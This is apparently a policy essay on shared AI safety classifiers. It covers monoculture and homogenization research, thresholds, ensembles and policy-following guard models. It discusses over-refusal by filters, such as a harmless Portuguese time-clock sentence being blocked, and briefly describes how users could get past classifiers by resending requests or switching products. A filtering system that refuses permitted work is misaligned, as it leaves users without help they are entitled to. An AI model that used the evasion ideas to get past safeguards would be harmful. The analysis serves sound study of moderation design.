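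OpenAI's moderation API does return scores, however, and developers on its forum found the time-clock error without seeing the weights. A downloaded model mainly adds independence, because a tester can repeat the same test on the same version years later without anyone's permission.

Explaining an error usually requires the training data as well as the weights. OpenAI could trace the false positive on "all immigrants." to its training examples, but an outsider with only the weights would have had to guess the reason.

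Developers seldom release a classifier's training data with its weights. François and colleagues list 20 content filters, of which 16 have public weights and only four have public training data. WildGuard is one of the four, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma are not. (The count may be one too low, because the same paper elsewhere lists a public dataset for NVIDIA's Aegis.) The Atlantic Council report similarly described access to code as "insufficient to fully understand how the classifier operates". Deployers still have to trust that the maker's training data and methods fit their own values and policies.

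ROOST and OpenAI have since released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open classifier that writes out its reasoning. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues that this makes moderation decisions more transparent. The written reasoning should help with a common complaint at the Convening, that developers often can't tell why a filter blocked something. But the model's explanation of its verdict may not give the real cause. The announcement offers the weights and a user guide, but no training data.

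### One fix for every product

If many products share a classifier, its maker can correct an error once for all of them. For example, when OpenAI upgraded its classifier in September 2024, it tested the new model in 40 languages and found that it beat the old one in 98% of them, apparently all but one. The new model's score was 6.4 times as high in Telugu and 5.6 times as high in Bengali. Any developer could get these gains for free by calling the new model, and very few would have built a Telugu classifier themselves.

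The same upgrade also introduced new errors. For example, the new classifier flags the Brazilian customer's time-clock sentence, which the older one lets through. Although performance in Portuguese improved on average, any product that switched models and blocked whatever the API flagged would have started refusing that sentence.

An upgrade can also throw off a deployer's thresholds. OpenAI said in its forum post about the launch, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, that thresholds set for one model should work very similarly with later ones. In its current guide, however, the company says that it plans to upgrade the model continuously and that policies based on scores may need recalibration. The developer in Brazil, who now blocks only above 50%, would have to check that figure again after each upgrade. That has hardly been necessary so far, since OpenAI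 was still offering the September 2024 model in June 2026.

Deployers can also pin a version, meaning they keep using it after a newer one comes out. OpenAI's model has a dated name as well as a "latest" name, and a product that calls the dated one presumably won't get the next fix. Downloaded weights are pinned automatically, so a fix reaches the product only if the deployer downloads, tests and installs the new version. Meta has replaced Llama Guard three times, and none of those releases changed the copies companies were already running.

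François and colleagues count control over the tools as a benefit because it protects developers from unexpected updates. ROOST similarly promises that gpt-oss-safeguard "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That reassures anyone who depends on the model, but it also means nobody can recall a bad version. Staying on an old version isn't always negligent. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor in the Qwen team's tests, so some deployers who skipped the upgrade may have been better off.

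### Competition

The policy consultants Betsy Masiello and Derek Slater argue in Techdirt's *To Foster Competition In Social Media* that each new online safety law makes it harder for small companies to enter the market, so governments that want more competition should make safety tools easy to get. The Atlantic Council report they worked on adds an argument from market failure. A company may spend too little on safety because it doesn't bear the full social cost of the harmful content it lets through, and free tools make it cheaper to do more.

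The report also describes the danger of relying on a private supplier. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a company that sold anti-abuse software, and took the product off the market. The researchers' first look at market data suggested that other companies had bought as many as a third of the past decade's start-ups in this field. Open weights protect a deployer against this because the downloaded copy keeps working, whereas access to a free API depends on the provider's terms. In 2022 OpenAI limited its free service to content from its own API, so a start-up couldn't use it with a competitor's model. By 2024 OpenAI was offering the service to all developers, but it could change the terms again.

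There is little evidence that safety laws make small firms want such tools. Shulruff and colleagues report that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, brought sellers of moderation software fewer new customers than many people had expected. The law is mostly about procedures, and smaller platforms were spending their money on consultants and audits to get the paperwork right, which a classifier does little to help with.

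This doesn't settle the matter for AI products, because the article dates from July 2025, before the European Commission had imposed substantial fines under the law, and concerns platforms that host users' posts. François and colleagues name the EU's AI Act and laws on child sexual abuse material among the rules that can require developers to control an AI system's inputs and outputs. A ready-made classifier would be more useful for complying with those rules.

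### False positives and local context

Advocates of shared tools are fairly open about wrongful blocks. François and colleagues call content safety systems "far from perfect" and say that classifiers often flag too much content about marginalised groups. For instance, early versions of Google's Perspective API rated comments as more toxic if they mentioned "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", and later research found that it flagged too much German text. François and colleagues add that a standard refusal can do harm in some high-risk situations. Markov and colleagues say there is "no silver bullet for content moderation", and they found the same kind of bias in OpenAI's classifier.

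They also accept that one set of rules won't suit every product. Meta recommended filtering by guidelines "appropriate to the application", and in *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) it said developers might be able to customise future versions. Mila (2026), a Canadian AI research institute working with ROOST on tools to protect young chatbot users, says general-purpose filters are not designed to detect the psychological signals that matter in those conversations.

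ROOST proposes sharing the model but not the rules, so each deployer writes a policy and gpt-oss-safeguard applies it. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for products with teenage users, on subjects such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls them a starting point and says that developers are best placed to understand the risks of their own products. Products will refuse different things if their deployers rewrite these policies, but if most deployers use them unchanged, those products will again share one set of rules as well as one model.

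Most of these concessions are about a single product whose filter makes mistakes and whose deployer should test and adjust it. The Atlantic Council report relays a broader worry that shared databases of banned material could produce "content cartels", because everyone would default to the easiest system available and unintentionally make it the standard. It says classifiers from outside suppliers raise similar issues.

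The report more strongly supports sharing tools that don't judge content, such as software for sorting reports and recording decisions. ROOST now offers some of these, including a rules engine that Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use. Each can write its own rules for the engine, whereas a classifier with a fixed taxonomy comes with its maker's rules.

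## The case against: the same request refused everywhere

Even if a shared classifier is both cheaper and more accurate than anything a deployer could build, as its advocates argue, sharing it can leave users with nowhere else to take a harmless request that it blocks. If three chatbots use different classifiers, a harmless question that one blocks will probably get an answer from another, but if all three use the same classifier with the same threshold, all three will block it.

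Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field grows the same crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to systems that share only some parts, such as training data. They fear "outcome homogenization", in which the same people get a negative decision from everyone they deal with. Most of this literature is about hiring and lending, and some of its arguments apply to chatbots much better than others.

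### Three products, 10,000 requests

Suppose three products each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests. If they use different classifiers whose errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse a given harmless request is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If they share one classifier, the chance is 5%, which is 400 times as high. The table shows the expected numbers when all three products receive the same 10,000 harmless requests, rounded to whole requests.

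| Products that refuse the request | Three independent classifiers | One shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,574 | 9,500 |
| One | 1,354 | 0 |
| Two | 71 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 500 |
| Total refusals | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Each product refuses 500 requests whether or not the classifier is shared, so no deployer would see a difference in its own figures. Sharing even reduces the number of requests refused by at least one product, from 1,426 to 500. It makes no difference to someone who only ever uses one product, but it hurts someone who gets a refusal and tries another.

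Bommasani and colleagues' measure of homogenization captures this difference:

homogenization = (observed rate of failing everywhere) / (product of the individual failure rates).

In the example, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.000125, or 400. Independent errors would produce a ratio of 1, and a ratio of 0 means that nobody fails everywhere. The researchers divide by the expected rate because inaccurate systems will fail some people everywhere simply by being inaccurate. They wanted a measure that would also detect accurate systems whose few errors fall on the same people.

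The ratio is misleading on its own, though, because it rises as the classifier improves. For *k* products that share a classifier with a false positive rate of *p*, the ratio is 1 / *p*^(*k* − 1). With three products, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the ratio from 400 to 10,000, even though the share of harmless requests refused everywhere falls from 5% to 1%. That share is a better measure of how many people are affected.

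Assuming that classifiers err independently can also overstate the benefit of using different ones. Suppose that 2% of harmless requests look so alarming that any classifier would flag them, and that each classifier's own unrelated errors bring its total to 5%. Replacing one shared classifier with three different ones would then cut the share of harmless requests refused everywhere from 5% to about 2%. That is a useful reduction, but 2% is still far above the 0.0125% expected if all errors were independent. The benefit of diversity therefore depends on how much the errors of real guard models overlap.

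### Rivals built from the same parts

Two classifiers from different makers may make similar errors because they were trained on the same data. WildGuard, for example, was trained partly on labels from OpenAI's moderation API. Bommasani and colleagues' "component-sharing hypothesis" is that systems with shared components will more often fail the same people.

They tested it by training simple models on 1,000 German credit records and US census data on 3.6 million people. The models predicted such things as whether someone has a job or health insurance. They either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a separate sample of the same size from the same source. Error rates were almost identical in the two arrangements, but the models that shared a sample generally failed the same individuals more often. In some cases, though, separate samples produced as much homogenization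 or more.

The effect was much stronger for individuals than for groups. For racial groups in the census data, the measure stayed close to 1. An auditor who compares how often a guard model flags messages from different groups could likewise find nothing wrong while the same individuals repeatedly run into the same error.

The results for foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. The researchers trained image models to detect earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities. They trained some from scratch and built others on CLIP, a foundation model trained on a large set of web images and text. To their surprise, the models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous. They guess that these models had picked up quirks of the celebrity photos, while CLIP's wider training kept the others from doing so.

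In a test with text, the researchers adapted one language model in three ways. Leaving all its parameters unchanged and training only a classifier on top produced the most homogenization, as the hypothesis predicted. But a method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged produced about as much homogenization as one that changed them all.

So two guard models don't necessarily share errors just because both descend from, say, a Llama model. Shared examples and labels seem to be better evidence, although that finding comes from small models and tables of personal data, which are very different from a text classifier with billions of parameters. Products that run the same version of a classifier with the same threshold do share errors, because they get essentially the same verdict on the same text.

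### When a more accurate tool makes things worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than what each user had before.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that its rival can also use. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would give it an independent ranking.

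The proof rests on two assumptions:

- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice. This makes an independent ranking more useful to the firm that hires second than a copy of its rival's.
- A firm does better when it hires after a less accurate rival, because that rival leaves better candidates behind.

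If an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the evaluators and gradually improves, at some point a firm whose rival uses it will do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. At that point, both firms would do better if both gave up the algorithm, because each would leave better candidates for the other. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, but both will end up worse off than before it existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

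The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates of random quality, the two firms do about 4% worse. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result drops from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, every firm should use it.

This result doesn't apply to guard models, because it depends on firms competing for the same people. A chatbot that answers a question doesn't stop other chatbots from answering it. If a shared classifier makes fewer errors in each product, it makes fewer errors in total.

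The value of a second opinion does carry over, and here it goes to the user. Someone willing to try all three independent products in the example would get an answer to 99.99% of harmless requests. But trying all three also helps someone with a harmful request. If each classifier has a recall of 90%, three independent classifiers will all block 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, of harmful requests, and the other 27.1% will get past at least one. With a shared classifier, only 10% get through, but they get through in every product that uses it.

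The literature on hiring hardly has to deal with this problem, because a firm that hires a weak candidate mostly hurts itself. With guard models, one good answer to a dangerous question may be all the person asking needs. Anyone who wants more variety among guard models has to accept some of this risk or rely on the answering models to refuse what the classifiers miss.

### A rule that no deployer chose

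Social media platforms have shared moderation tools for longer than AI products have. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) uses databases of digital fingerprints as its main examples. These databases let platforms automatically block copies of known images. The early ones covered images of child sexual abuse, and at the end of 2016, large platforms announced another for terrorist content. If one platform adds an image by mistake, the others are likely to remove it too.

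Errors happen even in the clearest category, child abuse images. In 2008 a British watchdog added an album cover by the rock band Scorpions to its database of such images. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most people in the UK could no longer edit Wikipedia at all.

Douek complains that nobody outside the terrorist-content consortium could see what was in its database or who had added it, and that there was no established independent way to challenge an entry. Members don't have to remove everything that matches, but small ones lack the staff to check, so they apply the large platforms' decisions. When ten platforms remove the same post, the public may also think ten companies judged it separately, when only one did. She sees a similar danger in classifiers such as Google's Perspective API, whose biases can spread to the platforms that use it. Those platforms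 included Taringa!, then the second-largest social platform in Latin America.

It is even harder to say who is responsible for a classifier's decisions. The Brazilian help desk refused a message about a faulty time clock, but OpenAI's definition of violence doesn't mention clocking in, and it is hard to imagine that anyone at OpenAI meant to prohibit the subject. The developer decided to block flagged messages without knowing that this would be one of them. Together, OpenAI and the developer created a rule against an ordinary Portuguese idiom, even though no deployer chose that rule and nobody wrote it down.

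A customer who wants to complain has no obvious place to go. The deployer can blame the classifier, and OpenAI can point to its guide's advice against automatic blocking. For shared databases, Douek proposes a shared appeal, so that a successful challenge on one platform corrects the error on all of them. That works for fingerprints because someone can delete the entry, but a classifier has no entry for "bateram" to delete. Either OpenAI would have to retrain the model, which could cause new errors, or every deployer would have to add an exception.

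Still, the alternative to a shared tool can be worse. JustPaste.it, a website run by one man in Poland, became popular with people spreading propaganda for the Islamic State. He had trouble moderating posts in Arabic, and one option was to remove them all. Joining the shared database gave him a much narrower option.

Douek would let platforms cooperate, with proper oversight, on illegal content that is fairly easy to define. For legal content that people disagree about, she wants each platform to make and defend its own rules. By that standard, sharing a classifier is easy to defend for sexual content involving minors and harder for harassment. OpenAI's API covers both, and a developer who blocks content based on its single "flagged" field adopts OpenAI's decisions on both.

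The claim that a rule nobody chose wrongs anyone needs an argument. A bakery that closes on Tuesdays for no reason is being silly, but its customers can buy their bread next door. If every bakery in town did the same, people would go without bread and could fairly demand a justification, and there would be none because the rule is arbitrary. The wrong comes from the scale of the exclusion, so even a rule with a sensible purpose may be wrong if it shuts people out everywhere and the purpose isn't important enough.

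In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) take a similar view, using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a decision point that controls people's access to opportunities. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and on how strictly it applies, from a weak preference to an absolute bar. Its legitimacy depends on whether it is accurate and whether there is a good reason to use it.

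Jain and colleagues imagine a society in which only warriors live well and a contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. Even if the contest is fair and every child gets the same training, a child whose talents lie elsewhere has no other way to succeed. They conclude that a severe enough bottleneck needs loosening even when it is legitimate.

They also argue that having several companies, or several algorithm designs, is useful only if it leads to different outcomes for different people. By this test, three chatbots with different answering models offer a user no real choice if they all send the user's prompt to the same classifier. However, a single algorithm could pass if it included some randomness.

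Randomness suits hiring better than it suits guard models. If a product chose at random among several equally good classifiers for each message, the customer with the broken time clock could get past a refusal by resending the request. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon could also keep resending theirs until a classifier allowed it.

A deployer may not know the problem exists. Jain and colleagues give the example of a firm whose software rejects applicants with gaps in their employment. The firm may see nothing wrong with this, because it can't see that its competitors reject the same people. Jain and colleagues want regulators to collect outcomes from the whole sector. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that no organisation may be able to fix homogenization alone.

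### Jobs, film awards and refused prompts

Raghavan has since come to defend monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture excludes more people than a mix of algorithms does. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one, however many algorithms the firms use. Even when every firm uses the same ranking, an applicant whom one firm turns down may still get the next job, because the people ranked above them have already taken others.

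A mix of algorithms changes who the ten are, but it doesn't necessarily protect them. Someone whom every algorithm ranks second can still end up with nothing if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan argue that either system can be more likely to shut out a whole social group, depending on what one assumes about the algorithms' biases.

They concede that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, an applicant would have a better chance under a mix of algorithms. They set this case aside because a mix would then have to create more jobs, which there is no reason to expect.

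But guard models do use a fixed threshold. They have no quota of prompts to pass, and answering one person's harmless question doesn't stop someone else's from being answered. Hedden and Raghavan's example of film awards fits this case better than hiring does. Every jury can choose the same actor, so Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people. Their main reply to the exclusion objection therefore fails for refused prompts, where their own reasoning supports the critics.

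They expect competition to limit the damage, since few people would watch several awards shows that all had the same winner. This pressure is probably weaker among chatbots. A deployer could attract customers by answering harmless questions that its rivals refuse, but it would first have to find out which questions those are.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about ensembles carries over much better. An ensemble combines several algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, and firms can share the combination. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ensemble led to the best hires, a mix of separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last.

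An ensemble of guard models could classify by vote. The table assumes three classifiers with independent errors, each with a 5% false positive rate and 90% recall.

| What the three products run | Harmless requests that each product refuses | Harmless requests that all three refuse | Harmful requests that get past at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different classifier each | 5% | 0.0125% | 27.1% |
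| One shared classifier | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| A shared ensemble that blocks if two of three flag | 0.725% | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| A shared ensemble that blocks only if all three flag | 0.0125% | 0.0125% | 27.1% |

The majority vote beats the single shared classifier in every column. It also refuses far fewer harmless requests in each product than the mix does, although more of them are refused by every product. Most people would surely accept that trade. The unanimous vote matches the mix in the last two columns and almost eliminates wrongful refusals, but each product lets through 27.1% of harmful requests instead of 10%. The forum member suggested a small ensemble of this kind when advising the Brazilian developer to block a message only if two OpenAI classifiers both flagged it.

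Real ensembles would do worse than the table suggests. If every classifier flags the same 2% of harmless requests, voting can't bring the false positive rate below 2%. Hedden and Raghavan themselves call independent errors implausible and doubt that ensembles are practical in hiring, where someone would have to collect every firm's information about the candidates. Guard models are easier to combine because several are free to download and all of them can read the same prompt. The deployer would still have to pay to run three models and accept any extra delay.

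Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it explores too little. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so if every employer rejects the same person, nobody does. In their simulations, separate groups that each learned from their own experience were better at identifying the best option than one group that pooled all its experience.

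This objection is weaker for guard models. A reviewer can tell that the message about the time clock is harmless by reading it, without waiting for a chatbot to answer. But someone has to read it and report the error.

### Rephrasing and switching

Bommasani and colleagues take exclusion from work, education and credit seriously because people need these things to take part in society as equals. In their view, this harm comes from missing out on every job or loan, not just one. Most refused prompts matter far less, and they are easier to get around than a rejection based on a job applicant's past, which can't be changed. The user can reword the question in seconds, try another chatbot, search the web or ask a colleague.

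Rewording a request is hard, however, when the refusal gives no reason. The Brazilian customer would have had to guess which word triggered the refusal. Switching products also involves guesswork, because users can't normally see which classifier a product runs.

Sharing a classifier adds to the harm of a refusal only for people who have another product to turn to and find the same refusal there. Some users can't switch at all. The customer with the missing entries needed help from the company that ran the time clock, because no other company's chatbot could have looked into them. That customer would have been just as stuck if every other product had used a different classifier, so the case isn't really an argument against monoculture.

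Hiring also differs because a guard model rejects a message rather than a person. If a classifier wrongly flagged a random 5% of harmless messages, anyone who sent 20 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one refusal. That would be annoying, but it wouldn't exclude anyone.

The comparison with hiring is much closer if the errors repeatedly affect the same people because of their language, their work or the groups they belong to. The early OpenAI classifier flagged the text "black women." If many products had relied on it, a user writing about her own life as a Black woman could have been refused by one product after another, and rewording her request would have meant leaving that out.

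## The view that settings and policies matter more than the classifier

Deployers can choose different thresholds, switch off categories, check only responses, or log a flagged message and answer it anyway, so many products can run the same classifier and still refuse different requests. The arguments for and against sharing a classifier mostly assume instead that a product refuses whatever the classifier flags.

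Companies that supply classifiers tend to take this view. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), which announces a new classifier, says there is "no such thing as a universal calibration for classifiers" because every platform has different data. The view may be right, but it also suits suppliers because it makes deployers responsible for wrongful refusals.

### The settings on offer

OpenAI's moderation API returns an overall flag, scores, and a true-or-false value for each category. A deployer can act on the overall flag, on a few chosen categories, or on its own thresholds for the scores. OpenAI suggests using the flag for a first decision and the categories and scores for logs, routing and human review. The prompt and the response get separate results, so a product can act on one and ignore the other.

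OpenAI's guide warns that a check on the model's responses can flag a refusal if it discusses harmful content, so a product that blocks flagged responses may replace the model's careful refusal with a blunt fixed message. The check can also fail and return an error instead of scores, and the developer then has to decide whether to let the message through.

The deployer can't change what the categories mean. A payroll company can ignore the violence category or raise its threshold, but it can't give the classifier the context that its customers write about punching time clocks.

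Cloudflare's gateway passes messages between an application and the models it uses. Liao explains in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* that customers choose whether Llama Guard 3 checks prompts, responses or both, and whether the gateway ignores, flags or blocks violations in each hazard category. In her example, a customer has set "Non-Violent Crimes" to block, and a user asks GPT-4o mini how to steal company data without getting caught. The gateway returns "Prompt blocked due to security configurations" and never contacts the model. If the customer had chosen "flag", the gateway would have logged the same verdict and sent the prompt to GPT-4o mini, which would probably have refused it.

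These controls are coarser than OpenAI's. As Liao describes them, each category gets a yes-or-no verdict and has no threshold. A bank that stopped blocking "Non-Violent Crimes" so that its staff could ask about fraud would also let through the question about stealing data.

Human review suits forum posts better than chatbots. A post can wait an hour for a moderator, but someone talking to a chatbot expects a reply in seconds, so the product has to answer or refuse before anyone reads the message. Review afterward can still reveal errors that the deployer can prevent next time.

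### What a threshold can't change

A threshold divides a ranked list of requests in two, but it doesn't change their order. The table shows five requests and their scores for violence, all invented.

| Request | Harmful? | Score | Blocked at 0.3 | Blocked at 0.5 | Blocked at 0.7 | Blocked at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which knife is best for boning a chicken? | No | 0.38 | Yes | No | No | No |
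| How do I scare my ex into taking me back? | Yes | 0.46 | Yes | No | No | No |
| How do I shoot a wedding in low light? | No | 0.64 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How can I hit my brother without leaving a mark? | Yes | 0.81 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Describe the strangled body my detective finds. | No | 0.93 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lets through the cook's question, which was the mildest false positive, but also the request from the person who wants to scare an ex. At 0.7 the photographer gets an answer too. The novelist's request passes only when the threshold is above 0.93, and by then both harmful requests pass as well. No threshold can allow the novelist's request and still block the harmful ones, because the classifier scores it higher than either of them.

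Varying the threshold from product to product does help someone who is willing to switch. If products use thresholds *t*₁ to *t*ₖ on the same score, all of them refuse a request only if

score > max(*t*₁, …, *t*ₖ).

If three products use thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, only one of the three harmless requests is refused by every product, whereas all three would be if every product used 0.3. But that one request is the novelist's, the classifier's most confident mistake. Different category settings could help the novelist more, because a fiction site might ignore the violence category. The person asking how to hit a brother could also use that site to avoid the violence check.

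### What a category's name leaves out

Choosing categories works well only if each one detects roughly what its name suggests. *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption for three popular detectors, one each for hateful, offensive and toxic comments. The study used a dataset that simulates the labelling behind the detectors. For each of 3,481 social media comments on political news, five crowdworkers read definitions of the three terms and judged which applied. The researchers then coded features such as sarcasm, threats and name-calling in 909 of the comments, and analysed the 823 that were directed at someone or something.

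The labels overlapped heavily. Of the 374 comments that most annotators gave at least one label, 244 had two or three. Features that aren't in the definitions also predicted the labels. For instance, annotators were more likely to call a comment toxic if it was sarcastic or contained a threat, although the definition covers only rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that might drive readers away. A comment was also more likely to get a label if its five annotators used that label often in general.

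Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that people who reuse a detector can't assume it will find the concept it is said to detect. They recommend checking the definition and labelling instructions first, and provide a decision tree for this. Their evidence is indirect, because they studied human labels rather than the detectors' output, and their definitions of "hateful" and "offensive" weren't always the ones behind the original training data. Still, a detector learns from labels, so it is unlikely to learn a clearer concept than the annotators applied.

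### Classifiers that read the deployer's policy

A policy-following classifier lets the deployer change what counts as a violation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the moderation API, whose classifier does not take the written policy as input and needs retraining whenever the rules change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the policy along with each piece of content, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A developer who disagrees with the verdict can read the reasoning, edit the policy and try again. A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy on posts about cheating, which a general taxonomy is unlikely to cover.

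OpenAI based the model on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company trained that tool by giving it policies along with content to label, and rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts.

Triton AI's *Safety and security*, documentation from the University of California San Diego, gives gpt-oss-safeguard a policy with a single clause: "A request violates this policy if it asks for credentials or secret keys." A visitor who asks the campus chatbot for the guest wifi password is asking for a credential, so the request violates the policy. The university could allow such requests by adding "except passwords that the university publishes for visitors".

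| Request | Original clause | Clause with the exception |
|---|---|---|
| What's the guest wifi password? | Violation | Allowed |
| What's my supervisor's email password? | Violation | Violation |

A careful human reader would give the same verdicts. A threshold could separate the two requests only if the classifier happened to score the first one lower. The exception separates them regardless of their scores, as long as the model applies it.

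OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and needs a lot of computing power. ROOST points out that reasoning classifiers write hundreds of tokens before each verdict, which makes them hard to use in live chat.

Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B, launched in October 2026, is faster because it writes no text. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) calls it a "decision model". It reads a policy and returns, in one pass, a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories.

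Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, which covers an earlier, smaller version, describes how the software joins the deployer's categories and the message into one string, with a special marker before each category. The model processes the whole string at once, and its internal state at each marker gives the probability for that category. A deployer might supply "Hateful" and "Insults", each with a one-line rule, and get back two probabilities. The policy and the message share a window of 2,048 tokens, so the policy has to be short.

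Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1 also scores many categories in one pass. The company warns that when a model answers several policy questions in one prompt, its answer to one can influence the others. It says it trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent, and it suggests rerunning doubtful decisions individually.

A threshold that works for one of these models can be useless for another. Baseten's page recommends 0.115 for PolicyLM-1B with a custom policy, or 0.435 for fewer wrongful flags, and warns that 0.5 misses too much. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, used a threshold within 0.00000001 of 1 for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard because the model's scores bunched so close to 1. Some verdicts could change from one run to the next, so the study ran the model three times and took the majority verdict. Editing the policy is practically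 the only way for a deployer to adjust that model's strictness.

### Choosing and combining models

ROOST and Musubi published a guide, *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*, when PolicyLM-1.7B came out. Ponak and colleagues summarise it as advising deployers to ask how accurate a model is on their own policy, what it costs at their scale, how fast it is, and how easily they can steer it when the policy changes. Ponak and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of 1996, when a profanity filter blocked people in the English town of Scunthorpe from signing up for AOL because the town's name contains a four-letter profanity. The guide's advice is sensible, though Musubi makes one of the models it discusses.

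The second half of the guide is about routing, including when a small model should pass a message to a larger one and when a single model is better. OpenAI itself uses routing for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then examines it.

This can reduce wrongful refusals. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. The first classifier flags 95 of them, along with 990 (10%) of the 9,900 harmless messages. The slower model then reads these 1,085 messages, about 11% of the total. If it upholds 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, the product refuses about 90 harmful messages and 198 harmless ones. The false positive rate falls from 10% to 2%, while recall falls only from 95% to about 90%.

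In this arrangement, when a widely shared first classifier flags a message by mistake, the user has only a short delay unless the second model makes the same mistake. But the second model can't catch a harmful message that the first one lets through, because it receives only the messages that the first one flags.

### How closely the models follow a policy

Three weeks after the guide came out, ROOST and Musubi scheduled a workshop to test whether safety models follow the policies they are given. ROOST's announcement, *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026), invited people to bring their own rules and compare several models' verdicts.

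A deployer can't rely on editing one rule, such as adding an exception for guest wifi passwords, to change PolicyLM-1B's verdict. Baseten's page warns that the model's verdicts depend mostly on the content rather than on a close reading of each clause in the policy. The page also says that the model flags some harmless prompts that look unsafe, and calls this "a property of the model, not just a threshold choice". PolicyLM-1.7B is larger and may do better, but Ponak and colleagues give no test results for it.

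Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, measured this problem in other models. They took messages that broke a policy and deleted from the policy only the rules those messages had broken. Every message now complied, so the verdict should have changed to "safe". With DynaGuard-8B, a classifier built to follow custom policies, it changed in only 36% of cases. With Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half the size, it changed in 64% of cases, or 82% when the model reasoned first.

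The researchers also changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect any verdict. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%. Li, Zhao and Xiao were promoting their own classifier and didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, which also reasons before it answers. It may therefore be closer to 82% than to 36%, but this is a guess.

These failures weaken the third position considerably. If a classifier still flags a message after the deployer has deleted the rule against it, two products with different policies will both refuse that message because of the model's built-in standard for what is unsafe. ROOST's *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* reports that one team looked for such built-in preferences in gpt-oss-safeguard by asking it about controversial statements without giving it a policy.

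In *SafePyramid*, the most demanding test of unusual policies, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used several AI models to help write three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first had plain rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed similar rules in an invented framework with its own terms, so that the model being tested couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety. The model had to name every rule the conversation broke and no others. The table shows how often it got the whole list right.

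| Model and method | Plain rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

This is much harder than deciding whether to block a message. The plain policies had about 16 rules each, and a conversation broke five or six of them on average. A mistake about any rule made the whole answer wrong. A product that only has to block or allow a message can get most of those rules wrong and still make the right decision.

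The 2% figure should still worry deployers, because they would use exceptions to protect harmless requests. Judging one rule at a time nearly solves the problem, but the researchers also gathered the relevant parts of the policy for the model beforehand, and a deployer would have to do the same. Policies with exceptions averaged 29 rules, so this method would require an average of 29 checks per message.

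The models also made mistakes that a careless human reader might make. GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword and missed that the chatbot was rejecting a claim or reporting someone else's. Models applied exceptions too readily because one phrase in the conversation seemed to fit them.

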